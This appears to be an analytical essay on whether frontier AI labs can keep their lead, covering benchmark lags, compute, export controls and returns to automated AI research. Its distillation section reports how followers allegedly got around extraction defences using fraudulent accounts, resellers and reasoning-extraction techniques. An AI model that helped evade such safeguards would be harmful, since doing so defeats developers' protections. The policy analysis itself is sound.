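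Some independent evidence supports a fast catch-up. On the benchmark for turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the British and American test. By August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, though the two test set-ups may have differed. However, Epoch's wider set of cyber tests still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. The exploit finding is evidence that followers can copy a jump in one skill within months, but it doesn't show that they have matched Mythos Preview overall.

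### Unreleased models

All these tests compare models that outsiders can use or at least have scores for, and a company may have better ones in-house. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch and 15 weeks before the public could use Fable 5, which scores about as high. If a leader regularly used its models for three months before release and its followers released theirs at once, a five-month lag between public models would mean an eight-month lag between the models the companies had in-house.

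Followers also sometimes delay releasing their models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work. Long delays at the frontier are not new. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and they estimate that Anthropic took about 114 days to get from a finished Mythos to Fable 5. So unreleased models make the true lag longer than the measured one, but they do not show that the lag has been growing.

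Unreleased models matter most for the argument about compounding, because a company can use them for its own research while its rivals cannot. They are also the part of the lead that outsiders know least about.

### Turnover among the American labs

The United States has kept its lead over China since 2023, but no American company has kept first place for long. In Epoch's index, Google took the lead from OpenAI in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI regained it in December with GPT-5.2, Google took it back in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI regained it in March with GPT-5.4 Pro. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 160, just above OpenAI's best. The lead therefore changed five times in under seven months, not counting Mythos Preview. In four of those changes, the new leader was ahead by about a point or less, well within the margin of error, so there may have been no clear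 leader for much of this period.

The lead kept changing in the autumn. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October. Three weeks later, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

This is evidence against the idea that being in first place already makes a company hard to overtake. If it did, changes of leader should be getting rarer. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models behind them. An American company that wanted to dominate would therefore face two near-equals at home and a large group of followers a few months behind. The United States as a country is in a stronger position, because it keeps its lead whichever of the three is ahead.

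### What a steady lag can hide

A steady lag of about half a year between the leader and its followers shows that diffusion is keeping up, at least for the skills that people test. But the capability gap can still widen if progress speeds up.

Even at the present pace, half a year can matter a lot. The length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a five-month lag means the leader's AI can handle tasks 2.4 times as long, and a seven-month lag means 3.4 times. In the CAISI evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were more than ten times DeepSeek's. These differences matter most for work that only one of the models can finish, such as a difficult cyberattack.

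Benchmarks also measure one copy of a model working on one task. A country with more and better chips can run more copies, and run them faster. Two countries whose best models score the same could therefore differ greatly in how much research, coding or hacking they can do, and a lag measured in months would not show that difference.

A better early sign of divergence would be the leader gaining points faster than its followers. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic has been gaining 25 ECI points a year, compared with 16.2 for Z.ai, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. If those rates continued, Anthropic would move almost 9 points further ahead of Z.ai every year, more than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. But most of that difference depends on one model, Mythos Preview, whose score is an estimate. Without it, Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1 points a year, and its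 lead over Z.ai would grow by only about 2 points a year.

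## How do followers catch up, and could a leader stop them?

Chinese labs have stayed within about half a year of the American frontier with far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, examines how labs with a tenth of the leader's compute can compete. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling every year.

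Ho considers three ways for a lab to make up for a shortage of compute. It can invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or train on the output of the leader's models. Only inventing better methods could take it past the leader, though catching up in the other two ways would make that easier. Each approach narrows the gap only if the lab with little compute gains more from it than the lab with a lot. If a new method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute is still at a tenfold disadvantage.

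### Inventing better methods

A shortage of compute can make a lab more inventive. DeepSeek developed a way to cut the memory a model needs for long texts, and a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that uses less compute. A lab with small training runs can also take more risks on unproven ideas, because a failed run wastes less compute.

Ho nevertheless thinks the leaders are more likely to find the next big improvement, partly because labs spend most of their compute on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

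$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the compute available for experiments. A lab with researchers as good as the leader's but a tenth of the experiment compute would improve its software at about 35% of the leader's pace. That figure depends on exponents that are only assumptions, but ideas and chips are not separate advantages, because a lab needs chips to find out which of its ideas work.

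Many methods also work better with more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, might multiply efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in one 100,000 times larger. A lab limited to small runs might overlook such a method, and would gain less from copying it.

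The leaders also pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the leaders still pay about twice as much. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern large language models, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size. DeepSeek's record shows that followers can innovate, but there is little sign that they do it faster than the leaders.

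### Copying the leader's methods

Copying can be quick even when the leader reveals little. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of its design had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much compute.

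Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Several labs built their own within months of OpenAI's o1, some with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Ho reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after o1 was announced.

OpenAI's announcement helped its rivals by showing that the method worked and was worth investing in. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has done something, others know it is possible. A leader cannot keep this information secret if it wants anyone to buy the product.

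But a follower still has to train a model that uses a copied idea, which may take three months even if it knows exactly what to do. In practice, followers don't have that knowledge. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy finished recipes. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their methods. One economic study that Ho cites found that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%, but Ho doubts that such spillovers could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

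When researchers change jobs, they take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a smaller French lab, but others move from academia or smaller labs to the leaders. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves therefore probably do more to keep the American labs level than to help China catch up, which fits with how often the leading lab has changed.

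Spies could steal either a model or the methods behind it. Stolen parameters would give a follower the leader's current model at once, but the follower would need enough chips to run it and would learn little about how to build the next one. Stolen code and research notes would help with later models, but the follower would still have to train them itself.

### Distillation

Training on a stronger model's answers can be legitimate, and leading labs do it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Ho's clearest example is DeepSeek, which used R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The scores below are for contest mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

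| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation cut the compute needed for pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by several times for a given score on GPQA, and by several orders of magnitude for a given score on MATH. This difference suggests that distillation transfers some skills much better than others. The smallest model in the table keeps most of R1's score on MATH but just over a third of its score on AIME.

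There is less evidence that distillation improves broader ability. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI's mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts. Ho concludes that distillation might make training several times as efficient across a broad range of skills.

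Training one model on another's outputs doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. If each contained 10,000 tokens, it could have collected 100 billion. Even at 1,000 tokens each, it would have had more than twice as much data as DeepSeek used.

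Anthropic made that allegation in February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

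ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for three labs.

These counts suggest the labs could have collected more than enough data for distillation to matter. They do not show how much of the labs' progress distillation explains. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* makes this point about both the agencies' and Anthropic's disclosures. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation.

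Distillation may not fully explain how followers catch up. A model that has to complete long tasks usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, and the follower has to build the practice tasks and pay for the training itself. Ho guesses that the three methods together shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but do not eliminate it.

### Compute or ideas?

A rival can catch up more easily when the lead consists mainly of ideas rather than chips. It may need only a conversation or a published graph to learn an idea, and the leader would then lose its advantage. To match a lead in chips, the rival has to buy, build or rent its own, and a government can obstruct that.

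Ho considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. The best statistical support comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and split the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into the effects of compute, progress shared by all developers, each company's own methods, and the individual model. Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They estimated that a model with a tenth of the compute would score about 64% instead of 80%, other things being equal.

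Away from the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold over the period. The title's "secret sauce" does exist, but it mostly helps companies make small models that are good for their size. This suggests that a follower can reach an old level with little compute but has trouble reaching the newest one without a lot of chips.

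Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes instead in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for research. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations each. A commenter on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the largest may have used more.

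The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Mertens and colleagues' data end in early 2025, with OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 as the best model. They count only a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, so their measure misses most of what has changed since. OpenAI's o3 did worse than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, but because of reinforcement learning it scored 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index, against 137 for GPT-4.5. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost identical after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mertens and colleagues also probably overstate how much compute at the frontier grew, because their best early model, Llama 2 70B, was weaker than GPT-4, which was already on sale.

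Many of the recent gains credited to new ideas may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment used tiny models, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier. If it does, departing employees will find part of a lead harder to pass on than a new technique, because they can describe a good dataset but cannot easily rebuild it elsewhere. Followers can get around this through distillation, which uses a good model's answers as training data.

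### A rough estimate of the lag

Compute and ideas together determine how long a follower needs. Suppose the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor $f$ each year and the follower's own compute grows by a factor $g$. A follower with $c$ times less compute than the leader reaches the leader's present level after

$$t = \frac{\ln c}{\ln f + \ln g}$$

years. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that $f$ is about 6. If the follower's compute triples each year, a tenfold disadvantage then means a wait of almost ten months. If distillation reduces the effective disadvantage to threefold, the wait falls to under five months, which is close to the lags measured in 2026.

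Another estimate gives a similar answer. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts $f$ at 16 to 60 for labs reaching a level that someone else has already reached. With a tenfold disadvantage and the same growth in compute, the wait would be about five to seven months. This figure needs no adjustment for distillation, because the models in the data already benefited from it. But the estimate is very uncertain, and results for individual capability levels range from about 2 to about 30,000. The close match with the measured lags is partly luck, and the tenfold gap is in total spending, not the compute for one model.

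Still, the calculation shows how a follower can stay only a few months behind without ever having as much compute as the leader. On these assumptions, blocking distillation completely would increase the lag from about five months to about ten. Ahmed's forecast that the crackdown and export controls might leave Chinese models nine months behind is therefore plausible, although no crackdown would stop all distillation.

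### Keeping the best models private

Nobody can distill a model they cannot query, and Anthropic already has better models than it sells. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026, in Chinese) reports that Anthropic's own charts show three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November one is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

Holding back a model loses the leader sales at a time when its compute costs nearly $40 billion a year, and it may lose the customers for good. If Anthropic holds back a model to protect its methods, OpenAI and Google can earn that money by selling models that are almost as good. A leader without close domestic rivals would find it much easier to hold models back.

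A leader can compromise by selling only to a few trusted customers, but the one prominent example is hard to interpret. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, yet a Z.ai model reportedly matched it at building cyber exploits within five months. By then Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the public, and the public evidence does not show whether Z.ai learned from that model or got there on its own.

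### Blocking distillation

A lab can look for suspicious accounts, limit their use, and show customers only its models' answers, not their reasoning. Followers have found ways around all of these defenses. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Chinese companies spread their requests over several cloud providers and over resellers that hide who is asking, and switch automatically when one route closes. They have techniques for extracting hidden reasoning, and they check the quality of the answers in case a lab is deliberately giving them bad ones.

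Followers can get some of the data without using a suspicious account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, writes that labs may be able to stop direct extraction but will have more trouble with followers who buy other people's conversations with the models. An ordinary customer can use Claude for honest work and sell the transcripts later. Anthropic would have to watch its customers very closely to prevent that, and many businesses would object.

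A block also has to cover every good model. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that Chinese developers turned to Google's latest models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. A follower that is five months behind can learn from any model better than its own, so it needs only one seller with weak defences. The three American labs could agree on common defences, but each would still profit from being slightly easier to buy from than the others.

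The switch to Gemini is also some of the best evidence that the crackdown had an effect, because developers would have had little reason to change teacher models if Claude and GPT had remained as easy to copy.

### Export controls

Limits on chip sales restrict followers' computing power, a part of the lead that cannot leak through conversation. In April, Ho thought it unlikely that the gap between American and Chinese models would narrow much over the next two to three years, because of export controls and because China would find it difficult to expand its own chip production. Meanwhile, American companies were building data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie, whom Ho describes as Zhipu AI's chief executive, had said that the gap might be widening.

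But Chinese labs can also get access to chips by smuggling them or renting them through foreign cloud companies. The longer the controls last, the more time China has to develop its own chips. The controls also guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers who cannot buy elsewhere. In September, China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

Anthropic's figures make export controls look less effective at preventing any single model. About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, can perform $10^{26}$ operations in three months. Only a country very short of chips would have no lab able to assemble that many. So if that much compute is enough to build a frontier model, export controls cannot reliably stop a follower that knows how to build one. They do more to limit how many experiments the follower can run before training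 and how many copies of the model it can run afterwards.

Export controls are also a tool for a leading country, not a leading company. They don't stop OpenAI from catching up with Anthropic, and a government that turned against a company could use them to restrict it.

### Tighter security

AI labs usually keep even the amount of compute used to train a model secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that disclosing it would have some downside for the company, but thought the public needed the figure to judge how fast AI was advancing and how to regulate it.

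Secrecy makes a leader harder to check. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence supports them. Such secrecy could also hide a growing lead from rivals who would want to respond.

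Security also hinders work inside the company. If only a few people may know about a method, fewer can improve it or notice its flaws. Using AI models as researchers could reduce this problem, because a company could share a secret with thousands of copies without telling any more people.

### Would leaks dry up once AI does the research?

Kokotajlo expects that to happen, because hardly any people will then know the secrets. A rival cannot plant a human spy among AIs in a data centre. He also thinks a company can stop its AIs from leaking much more easily than it can stop an industry full of people, and that the leader's AI would be good enough at cyber defence to keep weaker rivals out.

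Labs have not reached that point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents, but the company says AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. Its staff therefore still know a lot that would be useful to a rival. Full automation would also create a new target for theft, because an AI that does the research must have the lab's methods in its parameters or in files it can read. A rival could then get both the methods and the AI researcher in one theft.

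A bigger problem for the argument is that insiders are only one source of leaks, and perhaps a minor one. OpenAI's rivals learned that reasoning models worked because OpenAI announced o1 and sold it. Rivals can also distill a model without an insider's help. Even a fully automated lab would have to show investors and customers what its models can do if it wanted their money, and rivals would learn from each demonstration what to aim for.

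Kokotajlo answers that the leader would keep its best AI in-house and sell the second-best. Followers could then distill only the older model, so distillation alone would leave them behind by at least as long as the leader holds each model back. The leader could reveal even less by selling finished products, such as a drug or a piece of software, instead of access to the AI that designed them. Buyers could still take apart any physical product, but Kokotajlo expects it to be obsolete before they can copy it.

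Whether he is right depends on how much the followers' own AI speeds up copying. Suppose the leader's research runs 100 times as fast as human research, and human engineers need three months to copy a new product. In that time, the leader makes 25 years of progress at the human pace. If AI makes the follower's copying ten times as fast, copying takes nine days, and the leader makes two and a half years of progress. If copying also becomes 100 times as fast, the follower is only three months behind at the human pace, as it would have been without AI.

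Kokotajlo assumes that the followers' AI would be much weaker. *AI 2027* estimates that when the leader's algorithms are improving 100 times as fast as they would without AI, a project six months behind still has AI that is worse at research than the best people. In that case leaks would hardly help the follower, because the leader would be producing new ideas faster than anyone could absorb the old ones. But the leader would first have to get six months ahead of everyone who could sell comparable AI, and the leading American labs have lately been within about two months of one another. While the gap stays that small, a follower in China or Europe can use the runner-up's AI to study the leader's products, unless the runner-up refuses.

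## Does automating AI research make a lead grow?

As long as people do most of the research, the leader and its followers employ researchers of similar ability. Once AI does most of it, each lab's researchers are only as good as its own best model, so a lab that improves its model also improves its researchers. In this software feedback loop, AI improves AI software, and the better software then does more research without needing new chips. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including model designs, training methods and data.

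Each improvement gives the lab more or better AI researchers, but it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A lab starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and progress keeps accelerating.

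### Returns to research

Economists summarise this contest in one number, $r$: how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If $S$ is software efficiency and $E$ is all the research done so far, then

$$S \propto E^{\,r}$$

To double $S$, a lab has to multiply $E$ by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the lab also has twice as many researchers after each doubling. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

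$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

Each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before at $r = 0.7$, the same time at $r = 1$, 0.89 times as long at $r = 1.2$, and 0.71 times as long at $r = 2$.

Two hypothetical labs illustrate how this affects a lead. They are identical, follow the same path six months apart and learn nothing from each other. The leader's software efficiency first doubles six months after it automates its research, so it is twice the follower's when the follower automates. The table shows how the gap then develops under the formula, and is not a forecast.

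| Months since the leader automated | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.2$ | $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 12 | 1.7 times | 2 times | 2.2 times | 2.9 times |
| 18 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times | 12 times |
| 24 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.9 times | no meaningful value |
| 36 | 1.3 times | 2 times | 5.2 times | no meaningful value |

The follower stays six months behind throughout, but the capability gap shrinks if $r$ is below 1, stays the same at 1 and widens above 1. At $r = 2$ the formula gives infinite efficiency before month 21, so it must stop being valid earlier. If copying cut the follower's lag to three months, the capability gap in month 24 at $r = 1.2$ would be a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.9.

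The table probably exaggerates how fast the gap changes, because it assumes that twice as many AI researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice they would duplicate some of each other's work and compete for compute. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for this by changing the factor to

$$2^{\,p\,(1/r - 1)}$$

where $p$ is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Their median guess for $p$ is 0.3. At $r = 1.2$, each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and after three years the leader is 2.3 times as efficient as the follower instead of 5.2 times. Whether the gap grows still depends only on whether $r$ is above 1, but with $r$ close to 1 it would take a long time to change much.

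### Estimates of $r$

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI does all the research. They divide how fast software has improved by how fast human research effort has grown. The best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI estimated an $r$ of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Eth and Davidson also cite Epoch's central estimates for four other areas: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

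None of these is a measurement of a frontier AI lab whose compute has stopped growing, so Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision figure and adjust it step by step.

| Adjustment | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Labs also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
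| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger clusters with new, easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The final range for $r$ is 0.4 to 3.6, with a probability of about 60% that $r$ is above 1. The median depends heavily on judgement. The largest upward adjustment assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of AI researchers, a figure based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that adjustment, $r$ would be about 0.6, and the leader's advantage would shrink.

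Other estimates are just as uncertain. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated an $r$ of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. That would favour the leader, but they thought the data were weak and called for experiments to test the idea directly.

The newest estimate, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is lower. Tadepalli objects that a single $r$ treats quantity and quality as interchangeable, as if enough first-year students could do better research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. He separates efficiency (how much research a given amount of compute can do on tasks AI can already perform) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can perform at all). Both have to improve fast enough, because with efficiency gains alone the remaining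 human tasks limit progress, and with capability gains alone a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks.

| Return to research | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both returns have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. The efficiency figure divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in staff at frontier labs, where headcount has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. The capability figure comes from the length of tasks that AI can complete. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, and better data on how fast it is improving would remove nearly half the uncertainty.

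So the evidence does not show whether the true value is above or below 1. The central estimates for language models range from slightly to well above 1, but they all extrapolate from a period when people did the research and compute was growing quickly.

This all applies to a lab where AI does all the research. While people still do part of the work, the loop is weaker, because better AI raises the lab's total research effort by less. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by 15%. Their rough figure for early 2025 to spring 2026 is 9%. Even that relies on Anthropic engineers' own estimate of how much AI helps them, which is probably too high. But the figure has been rising, and it could reach 15% before AI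 can do all the research.

### The initial speed-up

Automation would also speed up research immediately, whatever the value of $r$, because a lab could run far more AI researchers than it has ever had human researchers. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute needed to train a frontier model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They guess that full automation would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two.

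Davidson and Houlden imagine a lab that replaces each researcher with 30 equally good AI copies thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour. Progress would speed up by much less, because the copies would duplicate work and the compute for experiments would stay the same. A simple economic model gives a factor of 15. Five AI researchers' estimates of overall progress imply a factor of about 10 for software, or 28 when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They chose a fairly low median partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easiest improvements.

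With an eightfold speed-up, the leader would make as much software progress in the six months before its follower automates as it would have made in four years at the old pace. This would happen even if $r$ were exactly 1, and an $r$ below 1 would not prevent it. If efficiency first doubles in one month and $r$ is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year.

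Combining the speed-up and $r$, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that the loop would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers not to put much faith in the exact numbers. The speed-up affects the result more than $r$ does, so a follower six months behind could face a much larger gap even if the loop never became explosive.

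### Would experiments hold the loop back?

Sceptics reply that thinking is only part of AI research. A lab also has to test its ideas, which takes compute, and automating research doesn't give it more chips. If a thousand automated researchers have to share one cluster, most of them will add little.

Whether this stops the loop depends on how easily a lab can replace experiments with more thought, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, and at 0 a lab needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions.

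In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how the labs changed their mix of compute and staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages, and two versions of their model gave opposite answers.

| What the model counts as the second input, besides labour | Elasticity | Meaning |
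|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | Labour can replace compute |
| Number of experiments close to frontier size | −0.10, indistinguishable from 0 | Labour is of no use without more experiments |

The answers differ because raw compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Each new generation of models was so much larger than the last that testing an idea at full scale cost more, even with cheaper chips. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. That suggests they were using compute to replace labour if the relevant price is that of raw compute, but that they couldn't do without experiments if it is the price of a frontier experiment.

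In the first case, an explosion is plausible. In the second, Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would require each discovery to make further discoveries so much easier that progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. They consider this fairly implausible.

The data cannot settle which version is right. There are 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This especially weakens the second version, because it implies that every lab could always run the same number of frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

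Davidson and Houlden reply to the sceptics that rising compute has not let labs run more frontier-size experiments, because the frontier models grew as well. If software improved quickly anyway, a fixed number of such experiments is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Improvements made after the main training run also need less compute to test. And automated researchers with plenty of time could try ideas on small models first, find bugs before an experiment starts and stop failing runs early. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by only 40%.

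Eth and Davidson add that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, an experiment at the new frontier takes just as much compute as before if the lab uses better algorithms to make its frontier model more capable. The lab can run more experiments only if it tests ideas below the frontier or gives up some of the gain in capability. Davidson and Houlden modelled a similar trade-off for training time, in which the lab uses part of each gain to shorten training runs. This hardly changed the probability of fitting three years of progress into one (57% with the trade-off, 56% without it).

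Another version of the objection is that many methods help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. Automated researchers could then invent excellent algorithms that would be useless until the lab had more chips. But labs may have found so many methods of this kind because they expected to keep getting more chips. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that don't need more of it.

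These replies make it unlikely that 900 times as much labour would add nothing, but they don't rule out a speed-up much smaller than the median of 8. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1 in their own model, which is between the two estimates. If the true figure is well below 1, the loop would weaken as AI labour became abundant.

A shortage of compute might not help the follower, however, because the leader usually has more compute. AI researchers also run on chips, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can run fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, such a lab would improve equally good software about a quarter as fast as the leader. The two identical labs in the earlier table stay six months apart, but a follower with fewer chips would fall further behind every month.

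### The ceiling on efficiency

Efficiency gains have a limit, since no software could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top scientist. If the leader gets close to that limit and slows down, its followers can catch up.

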